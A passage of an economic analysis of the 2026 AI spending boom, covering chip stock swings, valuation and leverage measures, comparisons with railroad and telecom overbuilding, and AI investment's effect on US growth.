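J.P. Morgan Asset Management warned that hyperscalers with disappointing earnings could quickly revise their spending plans, which would hurt companies all the way down the supply chain. They could quickly cut orders they haven't yet placed, but spending already committed under leases and contracts would be harder to cut quickly. Investors were also giving them more reason to economize. In July, after Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public, J.P. Morgan's strategists wrote that the market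 was becoming more critical of heavy spending.

This makes it difficult to diversify within AI. J.P. Morgan Asset Management recommended looking beyond the largest companies to power grids, cooling and data center equipment. An investor who follows that advice owns more companies, but many of them still depend on the same few customers. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* offers a better test by counting how many truly different sources of return a portfolio has. By that test, some grid and electrical equipment companies are worth adding because factories and ordinary electricity users also need their products, while a company that makes cooling systems only for AI servers adds much less.

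### Was growth spreading by mid-2026?

The main reply to worries about concentration is that other companies have started to catch up. According to Gupta and Roberts, all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 increased their revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and 86% of companies beat analysts' earnings forecasts. Analysts usually lower their forecasts just before companies report, but J.P. Morgan found that they raised them by 3.4% between late March and late June, the biggest such increase since 2021. In *Rear Window*, a note of 1 September, Cembalest (2026) agreed that earnings growth was broader than in 2024 and 2025, when AI was the main driver.

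Cembalest's percentage should fall quickly if this continues. If the 42 companies and the rest of the index had both increased their earnings by 20% after December 2025, the group's share of earnings growth since 2022 would have dropped from 66% to about 53%. To keep it at 66%, the group's earnings would have to grow nearly four times as fast as those of the rest of the index. The bottom of Cembalest's range was still 65% in June. Unless he was using old earnings figures, growth had not spread very far by the first quarter, when other income was also inflating the group's profits.

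Some of the later broadening still depended on AI spending. Capital Group's *How AI is reshaping US equity markets* listed industrials, utilities and materials among the year's stronger sectors up to March and linked their strength to data centers, which need steel, concrete and electrical equipment. J.P. Morgan reported that banks had near-record trading revenue and a revival in mergers and share sales, but some of their business also came from financing AI. Energy companies did well because of the war with Iran, which is unlikely to raise their profits permanently.

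Cembalest saw a "powerful trickle-down effect" from the hyperscalers, whose capex and R&D had risen from $460 billion in 2024 to $870 billion over the latest 12 months. As evidence, he used the number of S&P 500 companies that analysts expect to increase their earnings. A survey of American manufacturers normally predicts this number, but since the AI boom began, it had risen by more than the survey predicted. This fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, because a manufacturing survey could also miss strong growth at banks and other service companies.

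Health care is better evidence that the market was becoming less dependent on AI. Few of the sector's customers are building data centers, yet its shares had kept pace with technology shares since August 2025. The hyperscalers' shares had done worse in 2026 than the S&P 500 excluding technology. The index could therefore rise without the hyperscalers leading it, but so far it had done so only while they kept increasing their spending.

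## Signs of exuberance in chip stocks

Chipmakers led the market in the first half of 2026, while the hyperscalers' shares lagged. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies weighted by market value, more than doubled between New Year and 22 June. By 4 December it had fallen more than a third from its peak. Cembalest and Panigirtzoglou published their warnings around the peak.

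Exuberance means investors have pushed prices beyond what companies' earnings justify. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, made the word famous in December 1996 when he asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had raised prices too far. American stocks kept rising for several more years before the dotcom crash (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon sees ‘exuberance’ in markets*).

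A share price can rise fast without exuberance if earnings rise with it. Suppose a share costs $100 and the company earns $5 a share, so its price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio is 20. If the price and earnings both double, the ratio is still 20 and a new buyer gets as much profit per dollar as before. If only the price doubles, the ratio is 40 and the buyer is counting on earnings growth. That can be reasonable if earnings are about to jump, since a share is a claim on many years of profits. For the same reason, a share with a low ratio can be overpriced if earnings are about to fall.

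### The index in 2026

The closing levels below come from two articles by Ehsan (2026), *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* and *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, and from EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

| Date | Close | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,083 | |
| 23 April | 10,079 | First close above 10,000 |
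| 22 June | 14,635 | Record |
| 30 September | 12,629 | Partial recovery after a 20.6% fall in July |
| 30 October | 10,689 | Down 15.4% in the month |
| 20 November | 8,409 | Down 10.7% in a day |
| 3 December | 10,002 | |
| 4 December | 9,362 | Down 6.4% in a day |

The index rose 45% in the two months after 23 April. Memory chips were scarce, and their makers gained the most. In May alone, Micron's shares rose 87.8% and those of its Korean rival SK Hynix rose 78.6%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*. Each company made up less than 1% of a world stock index at the start of the month, but together they accounted for 17% of its 5.2% return.

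The economist in that headline is Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor. He measured return dispersion, which is how widely individual stocks' returns differ within a month. It averages 7.6%, but in April and May 2026 it was 15.0% and 15.6%. Since 1995, only December 1999 and February 2000 had been higher. This is the closest match between 2026 and the last months of the dotcom boom, but it shows only how widely returns differed. Lamont accepted that stocks could have moved for good reasons, as many did in 2020 when the pandemic changed what companies were worth.

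Chip stocks fell more than 10% in early June after a strong jobs report revived fears of higher interest rates and the chipmaker Broadcom gave weak guidance, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’*. Bank of America saw "too many red flags" and advised clients to take profits and hold cash. Kim (2026) reported in *JPMorgan turns cautious, BofA urges profit-taking* that JPMorgan's trading desk also turned cautious but was comfortable buying the dip. Clients who bought gained over the next two weeks as the index recovered to a record on 22 June, but those who held on after that would have done much better following Bank of America's advice.

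The turn came the next day, when SK Hynix said it planned to slow its AI memory business and the Kospi, South Korea's main stock index, had its fifth-worst day ever (Ma, 2026, *AI boom may be on its last legs*). By the end of July, the American chip index was down nearly 24%. Strategists at J.P. Morgan's private bank blamed crowded positions, doubts about AI spending, and a 0.27-percentage-point rise in real (inflation-adjusted) bond yields over six weeks (Gupta and Roberts, 2026, *Rotation, not reckoning*).

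Higher yields can explain only a small part of a fall that large. A simple way to value a share is to divide its yearly cash by the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If that gap widens from 4% to 4.27%, the value drops by about 6%. Most of the other 18 points must have come from lower expectations or from investors leaving a crowded trade.

The autumn was worse, with the index's first back-to-back monthly falls of more than 10% since 2008 in October and November. It fell 12.25% on 5 November, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026), and the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost $2.3 trillion of value. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* that "nobody announced bad news." The news agency AFP thought investors were weighing whether officials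 elected that week would curb data center construction, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026).

Some of the later events concerned only Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive, and the finance chief took over temporarily. Nvidia's shares fell 4.3% while Broadcom's and AMD's rose more than 5%, according to headlines carried with 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块盘中普遍下跌，费城半导体指数跌4.29%* (2026). Nvidia lost 25% over November. The fall on 4 December was broader and followed the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled almost 20% below the company's internal target.

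On 4 December the index was still 32% above its level at New Year, but it was 36% below its June peak and needed to rise 56% to return to it. The S&P 500 was only about 1% lower than in late June, so the crash in chip stocks had not yet spread to the broader market.

### What JPMorgan's signs measure

Cembalest's page of charts begins with the gap between the chip index and its average close over the previous 200 trading days (about ten months). In mid-June the gap was at levels last seen in the dotcom boom. It measures how fast the index has risen. An index that doubles at a steady rate over 200 days finishes 39% above its average, and a larger gap requires a faster rise. The calculation doesn't include earnings, so the gap doesn't show whether a rise is justified or exuberant. The gap can also close without a fall in prices, because the average catches up if prices stand still for long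 enough.

Hedge funds are private investment funds that can borrow and can bet against stocks as well as buy them. Cembalest used Morgan Stanley's figures for the share of the funds' net exposure (stocks they own minus stocks they have bet against) that was in chip and hardware companies. The Decoder read the chart as showing a record share. This share is a fair guide to how many professional investors might want to sell at once, but it also rises when chip stocks do, even if the funds buy nothing. If a fund has $20 million of its $100 million in chip stocks and those stocks double in value while the rest stay flat, their share goes from 20% to 33%.

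Margin loans in Korea, which investors take from brokers to buy shares, had roughly tripled since 2020. The chipmakers SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the Korean market. Margin loans can make a fall in share prices much steeper because brokers can force sales. Suppose an investor owns $100 of shares and owes $50 on them, and the broker requires the shares to be worth at least 1.4 times the loan. If the shares fall more than 30%, to below $70, the broker can sell them without the investor's consent.

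The tripling in loans is less alarming than it sounds, because Korean share prices had also tripled, and in just one year, as Lamont pointed out in *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*. Unless Korean stocks had done terribly between 2020 and 2025, the loans had grown no faster than the shares behind them. Borrowing also looked stretched in the United States, where LPL Research's *Weekly Market Commentary* (2026) put the rise in margin debt in the 98th percentile of the past 30 years.

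Cembalest also pointed to trading in chip stock options, especially by small investors. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and its price is called the premium. The buyer risks only the premium and can multiply it many times if the share soars, so heavy call buying is a decent sign of speculation. The total premium investors paid for chip options was about five times its 2020 average. Part of that increase was automatic, because a typical option's premium rises roughly in line with both the share price and its volatility. If both double, the same number of contracts costs about four times as much.

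Options trading can push up share prices. A dealer who sells calls on a million shares usually buys some of the shares as protection, perhaps 500,000 at first. If the price rises and the calls become more likely to pay out, the dealer might need 700,000 and have to buy another 200,000 while the price is already rising. When the price falls, the dealer sells them again.

JPMorgan's comparison of chip stocks' weight in the index with their share of revenue comes closest to testing whether their prices were too high for the underlying business. Dividing the first by the second gives the companies' price-to-sales ratio relative to the market's. For example, if chip companies make up 15% of an index's value and 5% of its revenue, investors are paying three times as much for a dollar of chip sales as for a dollar of average sales. That is excessive if chip companies are about as profitable as everyone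 else. But if they keep 36 cents of each dollar of sales as profit and the average company keeps 12, their P/E ratio is no higher than the market's. What the comparison shows therefore depends on margins, and it is most useful to someone who expects competition or a glut to bring them down.

Such signs have been a poor guide to timing. On 5 June, Gupta and Roberts (2026) reported in *Is the momentum trade over?* that stocks' returns in the year after a 100-day stretch with at least 20 record highs had been no different from usual. Morningstar's *Markets Brief* described momentum as more extreme than in the dotcom years, but included a strategist's caution that this might not mean an imminent reversal. LPL said much the same a week after the peak.

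The June warnings happened to be very well timed, but earlier ones weren't. Jamie Dimon told Fortune in October 2025 that some asset prices were "in some form of bubble territory". An investor who sold chip stocks at the end of that year would have missed a 32% gain, even after the index's later losses. The signs were better evidence of how far prices could fall than of when they would fall.

### Why a fall can feed on itself

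Many trading funds limit their value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss they should exceed only rarely. A common version is the loss to expect on the worst day in a hundred. If returns follow a normal distribution, that day is 2.326 standard deviations below average, so the largest position a fund can hold is:

Position = VaR limit ÷ (2.326 × daily volatility)

With a limit of $10 million and chip stocks that typically move 2% a day, the fund can hold about $215 million of them. If daily volatility rises to 4%, it can hold only about $107 million, so it must sell half its position even if its managers still like the stocks. In what traders call a VaR shock, selling by many funds that own the same shares makes prices more volatile, which further reduces the amount every fund can hold.

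In practice the selling is less mechanical. Funds often estimate volatility from several weeks of prices, so the estimate responds only gradually to one bad day, and managers can sometimes get permission to exceed a limit. But assuming a normal distribution understates the risk of chip stocks. At 2% volatility, the fall on 5 November was six standard deviations, which should almost never happen under that assumption. A $215 million position would have lost $26 million that day, against a limit of $10 million. The index fell by more than 10% again 15 days later.

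Leveraged funds, which small investors can buy like any share, have less discretion. They promise a multiple of an index's daily return and must adjust their holdings every day to deliver it. The table shows how this works for two funds that each start the day with $100 million of investors' money. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Twice the index, up 10% | Twice the index, down 10% | Three times the index, down 10% |
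|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure at the start | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Exposure after the move | 220 | 180 | 270 |
| Investors' money after the move | 120 | 80 | 70 |
| Exposure needed for the next day | 240 | 160 | 210 |
| Trade | Buy 20 | Sell 20 | Sell 60 |

The required trade is L × (L − 1) × assets × the index's return, where L is the multiple, so tripling the return takes three times as much trading as doubling it. Funds that bet against an index add to the same pressure, since an L of −1 again gives $20 million of buying after a 10% rise.

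Leveraged chip funds rebalance near the end of the day, always trading in the direction prices have already moved. Cembalest called the subject "very wonky but worth understanding" and reproduced a Morgan Stanley estimate that this rebalancing had five times as much market impact as in early 2024. On 5 November, a fund designed to deliver three times the index's return would have lost about 37% of its value and had to sell shares worth nearly three-quarters of its value that morning, or more than $7 billion for a $10 billion fund.

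Both mechanisms add to a move that something else has started, and in April and May they added to the rise in prices. Leveraged funds also become less dangerous as they lose money, because a fund that has shrunk by a third has a third less to trade. On 24 June JPMorgan's strategists raised their year-end target for the S&P 500 to 7,800 but warned that crowded momentum trades faced a "high probability of a flash-crash". November's falls fit that description quite well. Forced selling probably explains part of a 12% drop on a day without much news, though the election had also given investors a reason to sell voluntarily.

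### The case that profits drove the rally

Exuberance isn't needed to explain rising prices if earnings rise as fast, and Goldman Sachs took this view of the whole market in May. Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026) forecast that earnings per share would grow 24% in 2026, to $340, with roughly half the growth coming from companies that benefit from building AI infrastructure. It also forecast that investors would keep paying about 21 times earnings. The forecaster Ed Yardeni called the rally an "earnings-led meltup", and Yardeni QuickTakes argued that a rally led by earnings should last longer than one led by rising P/E ratios.

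Past manias also reached higher ratios. Gupta and Roberts compared the AI trade with the Nifty Fifty, a group of American companies popular with investors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, whose P/E ratios were nearly double the S&P 500's 2026 ratio. John Higgins, chief markets economist at Capital Economics, compared it with the dotcom years. On his measure, apparently the premium over other stocks' P/E ratios, the information technology sector peaked at nearly 75% in late 2024, compared with more than 150% around 2000. By March 2026 the ratio had dropped to its lowest since the pandemic, according to *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026). Higgins took that reading before the spring surge, so it doesn't reflect the prices that worried JPMorgan in June.

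Nvidia's latest results are the best evidence that today's chip companies differ from the dotcom companies that had soaring share prices and no profits. In the quarter to 25 October, its revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centers. The company expects about $130 billion in the current quarter. Other suppliers are growing too. Marvell, which makes networking chips for data centers, increased its revenue by 52%.

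Nvidia also looks cheap. Its net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua, or about $260 billion at an annual rate. At the end-of-November price of $152.55 and with roughly 24 billion shares, the company was valued at about 14 times those earnings, well below Goldman's multiple for the average large company. Some of the income may come from gains on its stakes in other companies, and without those gains the ratio would be somewhat higher. Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for its detailed quarterly filing and expects to submit it by 9 December. The delay isn't evidence that the results are wrong, but analysts will want to see the filing before relying heavily on one quarter.

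Chipmakers' profits were real and explain a large part of the rally. But Nvidia's shares lost a quarter of their value in the same month that the company reported its revenue had doubled, so investors had evidently been paying for more than existing profits.

### When expected profits are the bubble

On 3 June Lamont responded to the earnings case by arguing that high profit forecasts are themselves a warning. Since 1985 analysts have predicted average earnings growth of 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, but actual growth has been about 7%. Academic research he cites finds that good results make investors too hopeful about the next several years, which pushes prices up and leads to poor returns when results fall short.

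By that standard, the 2026 forecasts were very high. In early May, analysts expected S&P 500 earnings to grow 20.2% a year over the following three to five years, already above the 18.6% peak of 2000, according to Yardeni QuickTakes. By the week of 18 June, they expected 23.1%, and 38.0% for technology companies. At those rates, S&P 500 earnings would nearly triple in five years and technology earnings would grow fivefold. At the long-run rate of 7%, S&P 500 earnings would rise by 40%, to about half the level analysts had forecast.

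A fivefold increase is very hard to reconcile with JPMorgan's own forecast that AI capex will level off by early 2028. If builders' spending stays at $1.4 trillion a year, chipmakers as a group can still earn a great deal, but they can't keep growing at anything like 38% unless they take a much larger share of that spending or find other customers. The 38% forecast also covers software and hardware companies, but they would have to grow even faster to make up for the chipmakers' slower growth.

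The P/E ratios that reassure investors use these same forecasts. Korean share prices tripled in a year, yet the market's forward P/E ratio, which compares prices with the next year's expected earnings, fell. Expected earnings must have more than tripled. Lamont suggests that analysts may have learned good news about Korean chip companies and raised their forecasts, and prices followed. Or prices may have risen first, and analysts "scrambled to update their valuation spreadsheets" to justify them. In the second case, the low ratio is not evidence of good value, because analysts raised their forecasts to fit the price.

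Higgins told Fortune in March that valuations had come down, but "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves". He thought demand for AI might disappoint, or that a weak economy might cut profits even if AI demand held up. In June he used the cyclically adjusted P/E ratio, or CAPE, which forecasts can't affect because it divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. It had passed 40, a level last seen before the dotcom crash, and its rise accounted for just over two-thirds of the S&P 500's gains since early 2023, according to Investing.com's *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026).

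Goldman's ratio of 21 and Higgins's of 40 are based on the same share prices but different earnings. With the S&P 500 at around 7,400, a CAPE of 40 implies average earnings of about $185 a share over the past decade, while Goldman expected $340 for 2026 alone. Goldman's ratio is the better measure if profits have risen permanently, and the CAPE is better if a building boom has inflated them, although the CAPE is too pessimistic about companies such as Nvidia that have plainly outgrown their earnings of ten years ago.

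Other warnings in the spring relied less on forecasts. Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said on 3 June that his bubble indicators were close to their levels of 1929 and 2000. Joachim Klement, a strategist at Panmure Liberum, thought AI was in a bubble that could last another year or two, and that investors might not want to sell yet. Lamont's test for a bubble has four parts: high prices, widespread belief in a bubble, money flowing in from investors, and companies selling a lot of new shares. In February he had seen the first three but not the fourth, and concluded there was no bubble yet. In June, SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in the largest share listing ever, and Alphabet raised nearly as much. Companies tend to sell shares when they think the price is good, so these sales were a more worrying sign than anything on Cembalest's page.

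Critics of the boom were no better than others at predicting its timing. In late June Capital Economics said the bubble was close to bursting but forecast a final "blow-off phase", with the S&P 500 ending 2026 at 8,250 before falling to 6,500 by the end of 2027. Chip stocks had peaked three days before that note, and on 4 December the S&P 500 still needed to rise 13% to reach 8,250. Lamont declined to give a verdict, recalling that he had thought Tesla absurdly overvalued in 2016 and that its growth over the next five years had proved him wrong.

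Chipmakers' reported profits were still rising in December, so the forecasts hadn't yet proved wrong. Lamont and Higgins were still probably right about June's prices, because those prices depended on years of growth that the hyperscalers' likely spending could hardly support. December's prices are harder to call exuberant. Nvidia's price of 14 times earnings is low if the company can keep earning what it earned last quarter, but the same share price would be 28 times earnings if its customers cut back and its profits halved.

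## How earlier investment booms ended

Whether chipmakers' customers cut back depends partly on where the build-out is in its investment cycle. In such a cycle, companies expect demand for something new to grow quickly, so they build a lot of capacity, usually with borrowed money. Too much capacity then opens at once, prices fall, and building slows or stops until demand catches up.

Overbuilding can happen even if nobody misjudges demand. Suppose everyone correctly expects customers to need 100 more units of computing, and five companies each build 40 because each hopes to win 40% of the new business. Each plan is reasonable, but together they produce 200 units, twice what customers want. Lenders often add to the problem by offering easier terms after the first projects open during a shortage and earn plenty of money. The projects they then fund take years to finish.

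The price war that follows can be severe, because a railroad or data center costs much less to run than to build. An owner with spare capacity gains from any price above its running costs, even one too low to cover the interest on its debt. Eventually the owner defaults, and a competitor buys the asset for a fraction of what it cost to build and can make money at the same low prices.

### American railroads

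American railroad companies doubled their track from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1873, while the population grew by about a fifth. They paid for much of it by selling bonds to American and European investors. Some lines were built long before they had customers. The Northern Pacific was to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast, mostly through country with few farms or towns. The banker Jay Cooke sold its bonds to ordinary savers at 7.3% interest and lent the railroad his bank's money when sales slowed.

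Cooke's bank failed in September 1873. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and about a quarter of the country's railroads (89 of 364) went bankrupt in the slump that followed. When the Northern Pacific failed in 1875, its bondholders had to exchange their fixed-interest bonds for preferred shares in the unfinished railroad, which didn't reach the Pacific until 1883.

Investors were soon lending again, and railroads added about 70,000 miles in the 1880s. Many of the new lines competed directly with old ones. For example, the West Shore Railroad ran up the Hudson River opposite the New York Central's tracks, started a price war, and was bankrupt within about a year of opening. J. P. Morgan, whose bank is an ancestor of today's JPMorgan Chase, arranged for the New York Central to take it over. In return, the New York Central's owners gave up the rival line they were building across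 Pennsylvania. Its unfinished tunnels sat abandoned for half a century until engineers used most of them for the Pennsylvania Turnpike.

After another panic in 1893, courts were running 192 railroads with about 41,000 miles of track, nearly a quarter of the national total. These companies had issued about $2.5 billion of shares and bonds. Their investors didn't lose all of that. Bondholders typically received new bonds with lower interest, or shares, while shareholders often had to put in more money to keep any stake.

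Most of the railroads kept running throughout and eventually found enough traffic. Between 1890 and 1910, the freight they carried more than tripled, while the length of the network grew by about half. The track proved very useful to the country, but much of the benefit went to shippers and later owners.

### Fiber-optic networks

In the five years after Congress opened the telephone industry to more competition in 1996, American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly with borrowed money. They included start-ups such as Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, and fast-growing carriers such as WorldCom. Equipment makers also lent to them. By late 2000 Lucent had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion in financing, so it was partly funding its own sales, much as Nvidia and the cloud companies do when they fund AI developers.

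The demand forecasts were badly wrong. WorldCom executives said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight.

According to a widely quoted 2002 estimate, only 2.7% of the installed fiber was in use. This exaggerates the waste, because most of the cost of a fiber route is digging the trench, and laying spare strands in it adds little. But the spare strands did push prices down. Better equipment also let each strand carry far more data, so the glut of capacity kept growing after companies stopped digging.

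WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, and most of its bondholders recovered roughly 36 cents on the dollar. It had committed one of the largest accounting frauds in American history, largely by recording everyday costs as capex, so the glut didn't cause all of its losses. Global Crossing had failed that January with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued all its new shares at about $407 million. The old shareholders, whose stock had been worth more than $40 billion at its peak, got nothing. Across the sector, shareholders lost around $2 trillion and about half a million people lost their jobs.

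As with the railroads, the assets lasted longer than their first owners. Level 3, a competitor that had narrowly survived, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion, including debt. Level 3's successor, Lumen, now sells fiber connections to companies building AI data centers.

### When the builders can afford their mistakes

The bank's most useful comparison with earlier booms is *AI-conscious asset allocation*, which J.P. Morgan Asset Management released on 15 September 2026, three months after the June outlooks. The study took about six months and covers five past booms, including railroads, oil and gas, and the US highway system, according to Institutional Investor's *Investors Need to Go Beyond Traditional Diversification Rules*. Michael Cembalest chairs the group that produced it, and Jared Gross, the firm's head of institutional portfolio strategy, is co-chair.

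In nearly every boom J.P. Morgan Asset Management studied, the early leaders ran into trouble. Some industries then went through years of competition, failures and mergers, while others quickly settled on one dominant company. The firm sees AI as different because large, profitable companies are subsidizing the construction. It calls this a "double-edged sword", since their wealth protects the boom from the defaults that ended earlier ones but may also let them overbuild for longer.

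Defaults can be useful because they discourage more building during a glut. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion to build, and a glut cuts its annual income to $70 million. A developer that owes its lenders $90 million a year will default. If someone buys the data center for $600 million, the new owner earns almost 12% a year, and nobody has much reason to build another for $1 billion. A hyperscaler that paid for the same data center out of advertising profits has no lender to stop it. It can keep the building, accept the poor return, and build another in the hope of outlasting its competitors.

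The study slightly overstates its case when it calls rich builders "a unique feature" of AI, because the telecom boom had some too. BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, was solidly profitable when it and its competitors spent heavily on 3G mobile licenses in 2000. By the spring of 2001 it owed about £28 billion. It repaid part of this by selling assets and £5.9 billion of new shares, and it split off its mobile business that year. BT repaid its lenders at its shareholders' expense.

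BT's experience supports the claim that rich companies avoid default, but not the claim that they can overinvest for long. Its shareholders forced a change of course about a year after the license auction. Hyperscalers might have longer because their debts are small relative to their earnings. At Meta and Alphabet, though not at Amazon or Microsoft, the founders also control most of the votes, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't easily force the company to invest less.

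Gross accepts that "at some point, organic revenue has to arrive," as he told Institutional Investor. In Chief Investment Officer's *Steering a Course Through the AI Capital Investment Boom*, published on 9 November, he wrote that even the strongest hyperscalers would eventually reach their limit. He thought investors might be starting to look harder at whether AI revenue could support the spending. The sharp fall in chip stocks that month suggests he was right about investors, though the hyperscalers hadn't cut their spending plans.

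The study forecasts that capex will peak at around $1.2 trillion before the end of the decade, or at $1.4 trillion if demand holds up, and then stay at about $1 trillion for many years. JPMorgan's credit strategists expected AI capex to reach $1.4 trillion as early as 2027. If both figures cover the same spending, the strategists' forecast for 2027 exceeds the study's main estimate of the peak.

### How AI compares with telecom

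The telecom figures in the table are approximate. The AI figures for debt, chip lifespans and capacity use come from JPMorgan's strategists and the companies.

| | Telecom around 2000 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest builders | Established telephone companies such as BT | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta |
| Weakest builders | Start-ups such as Global Crossing | CoreWeave and other specialist cloud companies |
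| Share paid for with debt | Most of it | 59% to 75% of planned spending |
| Life of the main asset | 25 years or more for fiber | Five or six years for chips |
| Capacity in use | About 3% of fiber | 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips |
| Annual spending as a share of US GDP | About 1% | About 2.5% |

The share of debt is surprisingly similar to that in the telecom boom, but the borrowers are different. Global Crossing had no other business to fall back on, while most AI debt depends directly or indirectly on companies that were making large profits before the boom. Companies at the edges of the AI industry are much more like the telecom start-ups. CoreWeave, for example, depends on a few customers and on lenders' willingness to keep lending, as the start-ups did. In the week of the IMF's October meetings, CoreWeave's bonds fell, and two Australian data center companies put off selling shares to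 the public because markets were too volatile, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

The strongest argument against the comparison is that AI companies can't install chips fast enough for the customers they have, while telecom companies built for traffic that didn't exist yet. But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of one in 2029. Railroads were also busy in 1872, the year before a financial panic, and the largest additions to AI capacity are still under construction. As in telecom, better technology also gets more capacity out of equipment that is already installed. If software lets the same chips answer more questions each year, demand has to grow that much faster to keep them busy.

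The AI boom is already larger than earlier booms relative to the economy. The five largest hyperscalers' capex of around $800 billion is about 2.5% of a US economy of roughly $32 trillion, although they spend some of it abroad. Railroads took a little over 2% of GDP for 20 years, according to Henderson (2026), in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*. Henderson also puts railroad spending at $173 billion in today's dollars, which looks trivial next to AI only because the economy was so much smaller then. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American AI build-out will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 through 2032, more than canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecom did. That projection assumes builders finish 183 gigawatts on time, so the spending so far is the safer comparison.

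Chips lose value much faster than fiber, which is usually taken as a reason an AI bust would be worse, and it probably would be for the owners. Someone who bought a bankrupt fiber network in 2002 could wait five years for customers. After the same wait, the buyer of a data center would have a good building, a valuable power connection, and chips that hardly anyone wants. About two-thirds of the money is going into computing equipment, so less of the AI build-out would survive to benefit later users.

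For the industry, though, the chips' short lives would help end a glut sooner. Suppose customers need 100 units of capacity and companies have 150. If the equipment lasts five years and a fifth of it wears out each year, the surplus disappears in 20 months, even with no growth in demand. If the equipment lasts 25 years, the surplus takes more than eight years to disappear. In practice, the surplus of chips would shrink more slowly at first, because most of them are new. But hyperscalers could recover from overbuilding far sooner than the telecom companies did if they stopped buying chips. Nvidia and its suppliers would suffer most, because the surplus shrinks only while customers aren't replacing their chips.

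### How much AI adds to American growth

Slower AI spending would also affect people who own neither the shares nor the bonds. The size of the effect depends on how much the spending now contributes to economic growth. Estimates of that contribution differ mainly because of imports.

When an American company buys a $100,000 server made in Taiwan, investment rises by $100,000. Statisticians then subtract $100,000 of imports, because GDP measures only what the country produces, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. If the company had instead bought $60,000 of imported parts and paid Americans $40,000 to design and assemble them, the purchase would have added $40,000.

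The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's first estimate. Business investment grew at a 12.7% rate, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). After the government revised its data in November, Menzie Chinn calculated that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted (*Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, Econbrowser, 2026). AI may therefore have contributed less to growth than the investment figures alone suggest.

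Analysts at the firm Euler estimate that imports subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from annual growth, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The newspaper gives third-quarter growth as 4.3%, probably the revised figure. If AI equipment and software added as much as imports subtracted, they contributed 1.5 points before imports are counted and close to nothing after. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had recently added about 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). He probably didn't subtract imports, since his estimate is so close to 1.5 points.

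The third quarter may have been unusual, since companies were rushing to import equipment before a 15% duty on polysilicon products took effect on 4 December. Chinn's comparison also leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which mostly employs people in the United States. AI's net contribution was therefore above zero but well below the widely reported figures.

Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* says in its headline that the United States could "be in a recession" without data centers. Growth averaged only 1.1% over the winter, according to AdvisorAnalyst, so subtracting Slok's 1.3 points would leave the economy shrinking slightly. But without the data centers, most of the equipment imported for them wouldn't have arrived either, so growth would probably have been slow but positive.

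By the same arithmetic, an end to AI spending would do less direct damage to the United States than the size of that spending suggests, because much of the lost business would be in Asia. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF had raised its growth forecasts for suppliers of AI hardware such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

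A fall in share prices is probably the greater danger for Americans. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes the third quarter's 3.8% rate of growth in consumer spending to stock market gains. If households spend three cents less for every dollar they lose, a $10 trillion fall in share prices would cut spending by $300 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP. The autumn's fall in chip stocks hadn't caused losses on that scale by early December.

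If data center construction slowed, computers would get cheaper and other builders could hire the workers. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter, after decades in which they normally fell. Baker argues that AI is taking workers and materials from other builders, who can't find enough construction workers in parts of the country. Construction of offices, factories and other business buildings, apart from data centers, has been falling since the start of 2025. Electricians who lose data center jobs still can't move into housing, though, until somebody wants to build houses, and high mortgage rates were holding that back.

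### What the IMF and central banks expected

The IMF's main forecast in October already assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate. With that assumption, it expected the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and the United States to grow 2.3% in both years, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). AI investment was offsetting much of the damage from the war with Iran and high oil prices.

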